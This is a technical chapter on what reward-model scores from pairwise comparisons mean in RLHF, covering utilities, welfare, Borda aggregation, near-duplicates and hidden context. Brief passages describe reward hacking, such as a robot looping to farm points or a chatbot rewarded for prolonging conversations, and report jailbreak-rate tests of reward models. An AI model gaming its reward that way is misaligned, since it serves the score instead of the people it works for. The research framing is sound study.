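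Order consistency of either kind is too weak for any use that depends on the size of the gap between scores. For example, a service might ask a person to decide whenever the reward model predicts a split closer than 60/40. If the true split is 55/45 and the model's scores are three times too large, the model will predict 65/35, and the service will decide without asking anyone. The model is still perfectly order-consistent and would pass every test of accuracy. Training a language model on reward scores also depends on the size of the gaps, because it weighs each gain in reward against the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

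## Scores read as utilities

Training a language model to maximise its average reward score treats the score as a cardinal utility. Leaving aside the penalty for drift, an even chance of a reply scoring 4 or 0 counts the same as a certain score of 2. Developers who then describe the trained model as best for its users also treat the score as welfare, the average of people's cardinal utilities.

The argument for this reading has three premises:

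- Each person has a cardinal utility for every reply.
- People make random errors when they compare replies, and these errors have a known shape and size. A person's utility gap between two replies therefore determines how often that person picks each one.
- Everyone has the same utilities, or the fitted number equals the average of everyone's.

As the previous section noted, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly if everyone has the same utilities and makes logistic errors of a standard size. With enough data, the gaps between its fitted scores then equal the gaps between those utilities. This argument for reading scores as utilities is valid, but its conclusion depends on whether both assumptions are true.

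### From order to distance

In the job-advice example, replies A, B and C had strengths of 1.10, 0.69 and 0, which puts B 63% of the way from C to A. If these were cardinal utilities, people would be indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 63% chance of A and a 37% chance of C. But nobody in the survey was asked about lotteries. Someone who values any recommendation highly might want a 95% chance of A before giving up B, while someone who dislikes long replies might accept a 10% chance. Both would answer all three comparisons identically if they never made errors.

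In a Bradley-Terry model, all the information about how far apart two replies score comes from inconsistency in people's choices, either within one person or between people. The gap is large if people almost always pick the same reply, but it measures how strongly they feel only if they choose more consistently when they care more.

People often do choose more consistently when the difference between two replies matters more. In the small repeat study discussed earlier, the choices people had marked "slightly better" were the unreliable ones. But consistency also depends on how easy a difference is to see. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes one pair of replies that differ by an obvious spelling mistake and another in which one reply gives dangerously wrong medical advice. If 99% of choices go to the better reply in each pair, both score gaps are ln 99, or about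 4.6. The less important difference can even get the larger gap. If many raters overlook a wrong drug dose, so that only 70% of choices go to the correct reply, the gap is 0.85, less than a fifth of the gap for the spelling mistake.

The size of people's errors also matters. Suppose one rater has a utility gap of 2 but is careless, and another has a gap of 0.5 but is four times as careful. Both may pick the same reply 73% of the time. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that choices depend only on the product of a person's utility gap and their caution, so choices alone cannot separate the two.

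### One gap, many populations

Now grant that everyone has cardinal utilities and makes errors of the standard size, but let people disagree. All three of these populations produce a fitted gap of 1:

| Population | Share for $y$ | Fitted gap | Average utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers $y$ by 1 | 73% | 1 | +1 |
| 73% prefer $y$ by 10, and 27% prefer $y'$ by 10 | 73% | 1 | +4.6 |
| 73% prefer $y$ by 10, and 27% prefer $y'$ by 40 | 73% | 1 | −3.5 |

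In the first population, everyone wavers and would pick $y'$ about once in four tries. In the other two, people almost never change their answer. As Saravanan and colleagues showed, asking people the same question twice would separate wavering from lasting disagreement, but it would not separate the second population from the third, because someone who prefers $y'$ by 10 already picks it essentially every time.

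The score and welfare can also point in opposite directions when the preferences are much milder. Suppose 70% of people prefer $y$ by 1 and 30% prefer $y'$ by 5. The share for $y$ is

$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-5) = 0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.007 = 0.514,$$

so the fitted gap is $\ln(0.514/0.486)$, or +0.055 in favour of $y$. The average utility gap is

$$0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 5 = -0.8.$$

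A reward model that fit these choices perfectly would score $y$ above $y'$, although people would be better off on average with $y'$. This happens because the logistic curve flattens as the utility gap grows. Raising someone's utility gap from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to their chance of picking the reply they prefer, but raising it from 5 to 6 adds less than half a point. The strength of the minority's preference therefore has little effect on the total.

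Halpern and colleagues state the result for a general link function $F$, which turns a person's utility gap into a probability of choosing. Unless $F$ is linear, comparisons cannot reliably identify the reply with the highest welfare, even when there are only two replies and the shares are known perfectly. The example above proves this for the logistic link, because the share would be the same 51.4% if everyone preferred $y$ by 0.055, but welfare would then favour $y$.

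A linear link avoids the problem because the average of a linear function is the function of the average. If $F(t) = \tfrac12 + ct$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[F(\text{gap})] = \tfrac12 + c\,\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}].$$

With $c = 0.1$, someone who prefers $y$ by 1 picks it 60% of the time, and someone who prefers $y'$ by 5 never picks $y$. The share for $y$ is then 42%, which correctly favours $y'$. But a probability must lie between 0 and 1, so this link works only if nobody's gap exceeds 5.

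The logistic curve is nearly straight close to zero, so the utility reading is a fair approximation when all the differences are small relative to people's errors. Suppose the same people make errors five times as large, so that their gaps of 1 and 5 act like gaps of 0.2 and 1. The share for $y$ falls to 46.6% and the fitted gap is −0.138, or −0.69 in the original units, which is close to the true average of −0.8. The developers would then choose the right reply, whereas with the original, smaller errors they would choose the wrong one. The utility reading also works reasonably well when people largely agree, but it fails when some people feel strongly enough to answer the same way every time.

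Developers can't avoid this by skipping the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on the comparisons, without fitting a separate reward model. But *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that, when people's preferences differ, neither DPO nor standard RLHF can be relied on to reach the policy with the best trade-off between welfare and drift. No method can always reach that policy from anonymous comparisons, because anyone could then work out the average reward by comparing it with the reference policy, and anonymous comparisons don't contain that information. A method may still come close, and the distortion bounds in a later section show how far it can fall short.

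### Trade-offs between prompts

Even a single person who never makes errors cannot convey utilities through comparisons alone. Whitfill and Slocum consider a developer choosing between two language models. The first corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 units to the developer. The second is slightly better on two other prompts, and each improvement is worth 0.2 units. The second model wins two of the three comparisons.

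Whitfill and Slocum use this kind of case to prove that no training method that uses only data on which reply is better can always find the model the developer likes most. Two models might differ on two prompts, with each better on one. Two developers could agree about which reply is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data would be identical, so any method would give them the same model, and one of them would have preferred the other model.

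The free constant for each prompt cancels when both models answer the same prompts, so it does no harm here. But the developer needs a common unit, so that a gap of 2 is worth as much on a medical prompt as on a request for a limerick. A Bradley-Terry model supplies a unit by measuring every gap against people's errors, but this treats an improvement as more valuable the easier it is to notice.

### Weights for kidney patients

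In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, and several sets may tie. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, broke these ties with a Bradley-Terry model of public opinion.

The researchers first asked 100 people which attributes should affect a patient's priority. From the three most popular kinds of answer, they built eight patient profiles, which varied in age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and other health problems (none or skin cancer in remission). Then 289 people recruited online chose which patient in each of the 28 possible pairs should get a single kidney, making 8,092 choices in total.

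The weights below are strengths in the model's original form. The last column gives them in logarithmic form, with the lowest profile set to zero.

| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | Comparisons won | Weight | Logarithmic strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | No | 94% | 1.000 | 5.89 |
| 30 | Rare | Yes | 77% | 0.236 | 4.45 |
| 30 | Frequent | No | 63% | 0.103 | 3.62 |
| 70 | Rare | No | 56% | 0.070 | 3.23 |
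| 30 | Frequent | Yes | 44% | 0.036 | 2.56 |
| 70 | Rare | Yes | 36% | 0.024 | 2.16 |
| 70 | Frequent | No | 24% | 0.011 | 1.41 |
| 70 | Frequent | Yes | 6% | 0.003 | 0 |

If an exchange treated the weights as utilities and maximised their sum, it would save one patient with the top profile over seven patients, one with each of the other profiles, because the seven lower weights add up to only 0.48. It would take 362 patients with the bottom profile to outweigh one with the top profile.

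The logarithmic strengths predict exactly the same choices but give different totals. Two patients with the second profile have a combined weight of 0.47, less than the top patient's 1, but their logarithmic strengths add up to 8.9, more than the top patient's 5.89. Even the logarithmic comparison depends on where one puts the zero. We can't tell from the survey which sum is right, because respondents were never asked to choose between groups of different sizes.

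Freedman and colleagues gave this as their reason for using the weights only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution with the highest total weight among those that achieve it. The top profile's weight is more than four times the next one because people so rarely chose anyone else, and they warned that this doesn't mean saving that patient is four times as important.

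In simulations of five years of matching, the standard algorithm found a transplant for about 62% of patients in each profile. With the weights, patients with the top profile got one nearly twice as often as those with the bottom profile, while the overall rate stayed about the same. Nearly all of the change was among patient-donor pairs that were hard to match because of their blood types.

Freedman and colleagues then replaced the weights with evenly spaced ones, from 1 down to 0.993, that kept the profiles in the same order. The results hardly changed, though they could have, because breaking a tie can still involve adding weights. Suppose one solution saves one patient with the top profile and one with the bottom profile, and another saves two patients with the second profile. The original weights favour the first solution by 1.003 to 0.473, but the evenly spaced weights favour the second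 by 1.998 to 1.993. Such conflicts evidently had little effect on the simulated exchange. The finding supports using Bradley-Terry strengths to order patients within ties, but it doesn't support trading off a patient's profile against the number of lives saved.

Even the ranking of the profiles summarises the views of people who disagreed. The fitted weights imply that respondents would choose the third profile, the healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily, over the top one about 9% of the time. Yet the algorithm would never favour that patient over one with the top profile if all else were equal. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) replaced the single set of weights with a distribution. Each respondent had judged all 28 pairs of profiles, which made it possible to estimate how much the importance of age, drinking and cancer varied from person to person.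 Each time a new patient-donor pair joined the simulated exchange, the algorithm drew one set of weights at random from this distribution and used it to score the patients who could receive that donor's kidney.

Freedman judged each method by the average rank of kidney recipients, from 1 (best) to 8, in the orderings drawn for their donors. The new method achieved a better average rank than equal weights or the Bradley-Terry weights, without reducing the number of matches. Some of this advantage is built in, because only the new method had access to the orderings used to judge it. Freedman also rescaled each drawn set of scores to run from 0 to 1. This is a reasonable way to give people with mild and strong views equal influence, but the rescaled scores do not measure how much anyone cares.

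### Advantage mistaken for reward

The kidney survey asked about outcomes, but in robotics and games people often compare two clips of behaviour. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that a function fitted to such comparisons may measure the quality of decisions rather than the value of what happened.

In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores each step, and the agent tries to get the highest total. The standard model of how people choose between clips of an agent's behavior assumes that they prefer the clip with more total reward. Knox and colleagues suggest that people prefer the clip with better decisions, as measured by the optimal advantage of each action. The optimal advantage is zero for the best available action. For any other action it is negative, and its size is the amount of future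 reward that the action gives up.

In a simple example, a robot loses one point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps toward the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. The total reward is −2 in both clips, so the standard model predicts an even split. But each step away has an advantage of −2, because it loses one point and adds a step to the way back, which loses another. The advantages add up to zero in the first clip and −4 in the second. If people judge by advantage, they will choose the first clip about 98% of the time. In a 2022 study, Knox and several collaborators found that the advantage model fit human comparisons better than the standard one.

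Engineers who fit a function to such choices and call it a reward have therefore misread it, but the consequences can be mild. If the fitted advantages are exact, using them as rewards leaves the best behaviour unchanged. It also makes learning easier, because the best action at each step has the highest immediate score.

The danger comes from another free constant, a number that can be added to the score of every step without affecting comparisons between clips of equal length. If the robot's scores are all 2 points too high, a step toward the goal earns 2 and a step away earns 0. The robot can then walk back and forth forever, collecting 2 points per round trip, with no incentive to finish. If the scores are too low, a robot that should keep working may try to end the task early.

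Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small simulated grids. They compared using the fitted function as a reward with taking the highest-scoring action at each step, a choice that doesn't change when a constant is added to every score. The two approaches performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these Knox and colleagues could predict which would do better from whether the agent could earn points by going in circles and whether the task was supposed to end. Including clips that continued past the end of the task reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Knox and colleagues generated all the preferences from the advantage model, so the tests show what happens if people judge decisions but don't measure how often people do so.

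Chatbot training has mostly avoided this problem. The training methods that Knox and colleagues examined favor the reply with the highest score at the current point in a conversation and ignore the scores of later replies. That is the right way to use an advantage. A developer who instead added up scores over a whole conversation might reward a chatbot for keeping the user talking. An advantage also doesn't measure how well off the user is, because the best possible reply has an advantage of zero whether the user's situation is easy or hopeless.

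### Putting a price on a better reply

To learn how strongly people prefer one reply to another, Whitfill and Slocum borrowed a method from economics and asked labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one. They collected over 25,000 such judgments from five labellers, who reported that naming an amount made each comparison take only about 6–10% longer.

The amounts clustered more tightly around zero than a logistic distribution would, which Whitfill and Slocum count as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. This evidence is weak because they pooled amounts from thousands of different pairs. The model assumes logistic errors in judging any one pair but does not specify how far apart the replies in a dataset are.

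A stronger test is whether the amounts improve training. Whitfill and Slocum trained some models with ordinary DPO and others with a version that fits the amounts people would pay. The second group predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56% less squared error. We would expect some improvement, since only those models were trained on amounts of money.

Their most direct experiment used pairs of models that differed on just three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%. These add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as correct when a labeller had no preference. This is good evidence that the amounts contain useful information about trade-offs between prompts.

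In ordinary chatbot training, the two versions favoured the better reply about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). Training on amounts did better when each pair counted in proportion to what people would pay (56.7% against 52.8%), but worse on matters of style (55.6% against 66.7%). On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, the model trained on amounts won 5.9% of contests, compared with 3.8% for ordinary DPO. Both scores are low and come from a small model, but this is the pattern we would hope for from a method that gives up minor improvements to get major ones.

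No money changed hands, and people often say they would pay more than they actually would. The method also assumes that utility is linear in money, so that an improvement worth $10 is exactly twice as good as one worth $5.

A larger difficulty arises when the aim is welfare. Whitfill and Slocum set out to capture a single developer's preferences, not to combine many people's. A rich user might offer $50 for an improvement that a poor user needs more but can pay only $5 for. Dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum do, removes differences due to wealth, but it also removes any real differences in how much labellers care about chatbot replies.

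### Comparing preferences with each other

Many preference datasets already include ratings such as "slightly better" and "much better". Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, argue that such ratings are poorly calibrated, because annotators who agree about which reply is better may still use the scale differently. They propose showing an annotator two preferences and asking which is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, then

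$$r(A) - r(B) > r(C) - r(D).$$

The two pairs can come from different prompts, so the answers help establish the common unit that ordinary comparisons lack. Enough such answers about a rich enough set of replies determine one person's utilities except for their zero and unit, as lotteries would. Training uses the gap for the weaker preference as a minimum for the gap for the stronger one.

In tests on UltraFeedback, a dataset with scores from several language models, one version of this method ordered about 8 percentage points more pairs correctly than the best alternative. It even beat a version of DPO that used the true gaps between scores. It used every preference equally often as the stronger of two. Another version of the method paired preferences at random, so strong preferences were more often the stronger of the two. That version ordered fewer pairs correctly, but its gaps tracked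 the true ones better and it was better for the quality of the trained model's text.

Chittepu and colleagues explain that the first version gained accuracy on weak preferences by losing it on strong ones. Accuracy counts every pair equally, so it can rise while a model gets worse at the comparisons that matter most. Their tests used the dataset's scores to determine which preference was stronger, so the results don't show how reliably people could make that judgment. The method also doesn't make one person's utilities comparable with another's.

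### Timing the answers

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Echenique and colleagues use this relationship to estimate the average utility gap from anonymous choices, even when each person answers only one question.

Their method relies on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology. A person gathers noisy evidence about two options, and the running total drifts toward the one they prefer at a speed $v$ equal to their utility gap. They choose when the total reaches $+b$ or $-b$, where $b$ measures their caution. The model predicts that they pick the first option with probability $\sigma(2bv)$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula, and that their average decision time is

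$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv).$$

In the earlier population, 70% prefer $y$ by 1 and 30% prefer $y'$ by 5. With $b = 0.5$, the choices are the same as before, with 51.4% going to $y$. But the minority decide in 0.10 time units on average, and the majority in 0.23. Echenique and colleagues derive a formula that weights each choice by its response time, so that very quick choices count for more. They prove that the weighted average equals the true average utility gap, here −0.8, whatever the mix of preferences. They also show how to estimate $b$ from the response times.

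Echenique and colleagues tested the method on real data from 98 people who had chosen between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They wanted to estimate how much weight these people gave on average to money and to delay. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, estimates from choices and response times reached about 0.998, while estimates from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The gain is consistent with the theory but small, since choices alone were already nearly right. The researchers calculated the target by averaging Bradley-Terry estimates for each person. That assumes these estimates are comparable between people, so the test can't show that the method measures welfare in any deeper sense.

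The main assumption is that everyone is equally cautious. If one person clicks quickly out of impatience and another out of conviction, the formula treats both as having strong preferences. The time people spend reading chatbot replies is another complication, although the model can be extended to account for time not spent deciding. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, but Echenique and colleagues note that recording them would cost almost nothing.

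### A second question for each person

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that one comparison from each person is enough to find the reply with the highest welfare, even if people never make errors and never reveal how strongly they feel. This seems to contradict the impossibility result.

Researchers can rank replies by welfare if they make stronger assumptions about utilities. They assume that each reply is a list of numbers describing its features, that each person has a weight for each feature, and that a person's utility for a reply is the weighted sum. They also assume that they can ask about pairs of replies that differ in any combination of features. A person prefers the first reply in exactly those pairs where the difference in features points toward their own weights, so the average difference across those pairs points in the direction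 of their weights. Averaging over many people, each of whom answers one random question, gives the direction of the population's average weights, which is enough for this ranking.

The method thus learns how strongly people feel about one pair from their answers about many others. This works only because Ge and colleagues also assume that everyone's weights have the same overall magnitude. Under this assumption, people can care about different things, but nobody can care five times as much as someone else about everything. If 30% of users did, the method would still count them the same as everyone else.

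Asking each person a single question can't reveal how widely utilities vary. If half of the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite, every comparison splits 50/50, whatever the weights are. The variation matters to anyone who cares about more than the average. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half of the people 3 and the other half 1. The average is the same, but a developer who wants to avoid leaving some users badly off would choose the first reply.

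Ge and colleagues prove that two different comparisons from each person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, because they show which views go together. One question about whether a preference is strong or weak also suffices, for almost any definition of "strong" that everyone shares. Developers could easily start asking a second question, but alignment datasets typically don't record who gave which answer, so two answers from the same person usually can't be linked.

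## Scores read as majority verdicts

If the Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices, most people prefer the reply that a reward model scores higher, because a positive gap between two scores predicts a preference share above 50%. If the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit, the scores can contradict the majority, so it can be a mistake to read a higher score as a majority preference.

Suppose 51% of people rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 49% rank them B, C, A. Everyone chooses according to their ranking, and every pair gets the same number of comparisons.

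| Pair | Actual share for the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 51% | 33% |
| A or C | 51% | 69% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

A wins both of its pairwise votes, so it is the Condorcet winner. But with C's score set at zero, the fitted scores are 0.80 for A and 1.51 for B. A developer would conclude from them that two thirds of people prefer B to A, when a narrow majority prefers A. The fitted scores rank the options in the same order as the Borda scores, which are 0.51 for A, 0.745 for B and 0.245 for C.

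### Why the fit follows Borda

The match is a theorem. Assume that each reply can have any score, that the preference shares are known exactly, and that the two replies in each comparison are independent draws from the same pool. As shown earlier, a fitted Bradley-Terry model always gets each option's total number of wins right. Dividing that total by the number of comparisons gives

$$b_i = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r_i - r_z)\big],$$

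where $b_i$ is the Borda score of reply $i$ and $z$ is a reply drawn from the pool. (If the draw happens to be $i$ itself, it counts as half a win.) Now let

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(t - r_z)\big],$$

which is the average share that the model predicts for a reply with score $t$. This function is the same for every reply, and it rises with $t$ because $\sigma$ does. Since $b_i = f(r_i)$, the reply with the higher Borda score must also have the higher fitted score.

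Developers often add a penalty on large scores, partly because the fit may otherwise have no finite solution. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the penalty adds a term $\lambda r_i$ to the right side of the equation. The right side still rises with the score, so the order stays the same.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. All four assumed that the shares came from a Bradley-Terry model. Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in nearly its present form in 2009. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied it to RLHF with raters who disagree.

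Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that a reply's Borda score is its average percentile across each person's ranking of the pool. In the example, 51% of people put B in the middle and 49% put it at the top, so its score is 0.51 × 0.5 + 0.49 × 1 = 0.745. A is at the top for 51% and at the bottom for everyone else, so its score is 0.51.

### Which replies are in the pool

If C is removed from the example, A comes first, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. It takes very little of C to reverse the order. If C makes up a fraction $c$ of the pool, then

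$$b_B - b_A = 0.49c - 0.01(1 - c) = 0.5c - 0.01,$$

so B comes first as soon as C makes up more than 2% of the pool. In chatbot training, the pool is whatever replies the engineers' models happened to write for that prompt.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two of five people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. If each person's ranking gives a colour one point for every colour below it, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins although three of the five people like blue best, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider a serious defect.

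Much larger majorities can lose in the same way. Suppose a pool has $m$ equally common replies, everyone who ranks A first ranks B second, and everyone else ranks B first and A last. Then B gets the higher score whenever the share who rank A first is below $1 - 1/m$. That threshold is 67% for three replies and 99% for a hundred.

Raters who understand this can exploit it. In the original example, the 51% who favour A could pretend to prefer C to B. The Borda scores would then be 0.51 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.49 for B, so A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF inherits this incentive to misreport from the Borda count.

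### Near-duplicate replies

Language models tend to write many versions of the same few answers. Halpern and colleagues point out that engineers can often find and merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to deal with. Suppose a pool of 100 replies contains one version of C, and the rest are versions of A and B. A then scores higher than B. If the pool contained four paraphrases of C instead, B would score higher than A.

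Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit is not robust to near-duplicates, however similar they are. In their demonstration, GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and stood in for three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons scored descriptions focused on romance highest on average. When the researchers added near-duplicates to the data, descriptions focused on art scored highest. This shows that the problem can occur, but the researchers caution that it doesn't show how common it is, and that real answers to "Describe Paris" may not divide so neatly by topic.

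Their correction gives less weight to replies that resemble others. If all possible replies are placed on a map, with similar ones close together, a reply's weight is the fraction of the map that lies closer to it than to any other reply in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two replies' weights. On a square map with replies at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of the last reply at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24. The two similar replies share the remaining 0.42, slightly more than the 0.375 the original had alone. Without weights, their share of the pool would have risen from a third to half.

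With these weights, the fit ranks replies by a weighted Borda score, and Procaccia and colleagues prove that near-duplicates then have little effect. In the Paris demonstration, the average scores of the three topics hardly changed. The result still depends on how somebody decides which replies count as similar on the map, and the proof assumes that people value neighbouring replies almost equally. A map based on wording might place two medical answers that differ by one digit in a drug dose close together, but people who noticed the digit would value them very differently.

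### Training on majority votes

Developers often reduce several judgments of a pair to the majority's choice. If each label reflected the majority of the whole population, every share would become 0% or 100%. A reply's Borda score would then be the fraction of its contests that it wins. Ranking options by the number of majority contests they win is Copeland's rule, which Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951. In the example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first. A Condorcet winner always comes first under this rule because it wins every contest.

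The sizes of the gaps lose their meaning, though, because the labels in this example never conflict. The fit keeps improving as the gaps grow, so their final size depends on the penalty for large scores or on when training stops.

Real panels are also too small to identify narrow majorities reliably. If 51% of people prefer A to B, a majority of three random raters will prefer A only 51.5% of the time. Labels from such panels give A a Borda score of about 0.515 and B about 0.74, so B still comes first. For A to overtake B, panels must favour A more than two thirds of the time, which would require about 460 people per panel.

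Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the preference share for each pair and choosing the voting rule afterwards. Both the Borda and Copeland rankings can be computed from these shares, so a developer could switch between them without retraining. But among rules that award points for each place in a person's ranking, Borda is essentially the only one that can be computed from the shares.

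### When there is no majority verdict

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when the groups are not equal in size, as they were in the earlier example. Suppose 40% of people rank reply x above y above z, 35% rank y above z above x, and 25% rank z above x above y. Then 65% prefer x to y, 75% prefer y to z, and 60% prefer z to x. Whichever reply is ranked first, a majority would prefer one of the others.

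A reward model still ranks the replies, because it gives each one a single number. The Borda scores here are 0.55 for y, 0.525 for x and 0.425 for z, so a developer would see y at the top and no sign that the majorities form a cycle. Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie, since each reply wins one contest.

With three equal groups, the Borda scores would tie as well. Maura-Rivero and colleagues note that chance variation in training would then put one option slightly ahead, and the language model would favour it even though people don't. They recommend maximal lotteries, which choose at random among options when there is no clear winner.

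### Scores that contradict everyone

Borda scores respect unanimity. If everyone prefers one reply to another, the first does at least as well against every other reply and beats the second outright, so it must have the higher score. But the theorem assumes that each reply's score can be set independently, whereas in a real reward model, adjusting one score changes others.

A linear reward model, which adds up a reply's features with fixed weights, shows what can go wrong. One way to build such a model is to freeze a language model's internal representation of text and train only a final layer on top. Suppose all raters value each correct fact in a reply at +1, but 60% value each joke at +1 and the other 40% value it at −1.

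In half of the comparisons, one reply has an extra joke, and 60% of raters choose it. In the other half, one reply has two extra jokes and an extra fact. The raters who dislike jokes value this combination at 1 − 2 = −1, so they reject it, and again 60% choose the funnier reply. The weights that fit both shares satisfy

$$w_{\text{joke}} = \ln 1.5 = 0.41, \qquad 2w_{\text{joke}} + w_{\text{fact}} = 0.41,$$

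so $w_{\text{fact}} = -0.41$. Two jokes and a fact won no more often than a single joke, and the model accounts for this by treating the fact as a fault. It will therefore score a reply lower for containing an extra fact, although every rater would prefer it. Comparing replies that differ only in one fact would fix this, but if such comparisons make up less than about 2% of the data, the weight on facts stays negative.

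In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove that a linear model can contradict a unanimous preference even when every annotator compares every pair. Their example has six replies and two groups of annotators, and a linear model could perfectly represent either group's preferences on their own. The result holds for a wide range of training losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss.

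If the majorities form a ranking that some set of weights can reproduce, a linear model trained on majority votes will reproduce it. But Ge and colleagues prove that no linear method that uses only majority results can guarantee that it will respect unanimous preferences. Their alternative fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the replies that some set of weights could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins. They stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not aim to outperform existing methods. A later paper, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), presents an algorithm for linear models that contradicts unanimous and majority preferences less often than the linear Bradley-Terry fit, on both synthetic and real data.

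More flexible models can fail too. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, with suitably bounded weights. But the proof fixes the size of the model first and then constructs a set of replies too complicated for it. The construction uses 1,683 replies to one prompt for a hidden layer of 10 units, and about 1.5 billion for 1,000 units. Smaller examples may exist, but the proof doesn't show that a reward model with billions of parameters would contradict its raters on an ordinary dataset.

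A large network's scores can still go against a preference that everyone shares if nobody compared that pair. If the training data contained only the two kinds of comparison in the example, it would not show how people value a fact on its own, so better data would help more than a bigger model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear model's scores match any preference that everyone shares, even for pairs outside the data, under idealised conditions in which the replies in each pair differ by the same amount and the differences point equally often in every direction. In the example, this would mean varying facts and jokes separately, much as conjoint experiments do with attributes.

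The failure requires complete agreement, which is rare among large groups of raters but more likely among a few voters. Hollender and Kraiczy apply the failure to systems that judge replies by a few written principles, treating each principle as a voter. Such a system could score a reply higher than another that is both more helpful and less toxic.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from a reward model's input, such as a rater's income, the instructions they received or a passing mood. Because the model cannot account for these differences, fitting it combines judgments from all contexts by the Borda count, as if each context were a group of voters.

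They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some people chose the more helpful of two replies and others chose the more harmless. At first, the reward models could predict the standard from the prompt, because most of the prompts in the harmlessness data were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When it used the same standard as the original raters, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time.

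Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B and gave them pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The jailbreak rate below is how often a reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often, given two replies to a harmless prompt, it scored the one people judged more helpful above the other.

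| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, combined data | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten score levels, combined data | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

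The Borda theorem suggests why the standard model trained on the combined data makes such mistakes. Suppose a harmful reply is at the 90th percentile for helpfulness and the 10th for harmlessness, while a refusal is at the 10th for helpfulness and the 80th for harmlessness. The harmful reply has the higher average, 50 against 45, so the model gives it the higher score.

The last four rows show the researchers' proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each reply. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and gives the probability that people prefer reply $a$ to reply $b$ as

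$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version assigns probabilities to ten score levels. A harmful but helpful reply should have a wide range of scores because the two standards disagree about it. The risk-averse rows score each reply by the first percentile of its range, which penalises such disagreement.

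The new models do worse than the standard one when they use average scores, so the improvement comes from the risk-averse scoring. With ten levels, risk-averse scoring lowers the jailbreak rate to 13.4%, about half the standard model's rate, but helpfulness accuracy falls by two points. The researchers tested the reward models but did not train chatbots on the scores.

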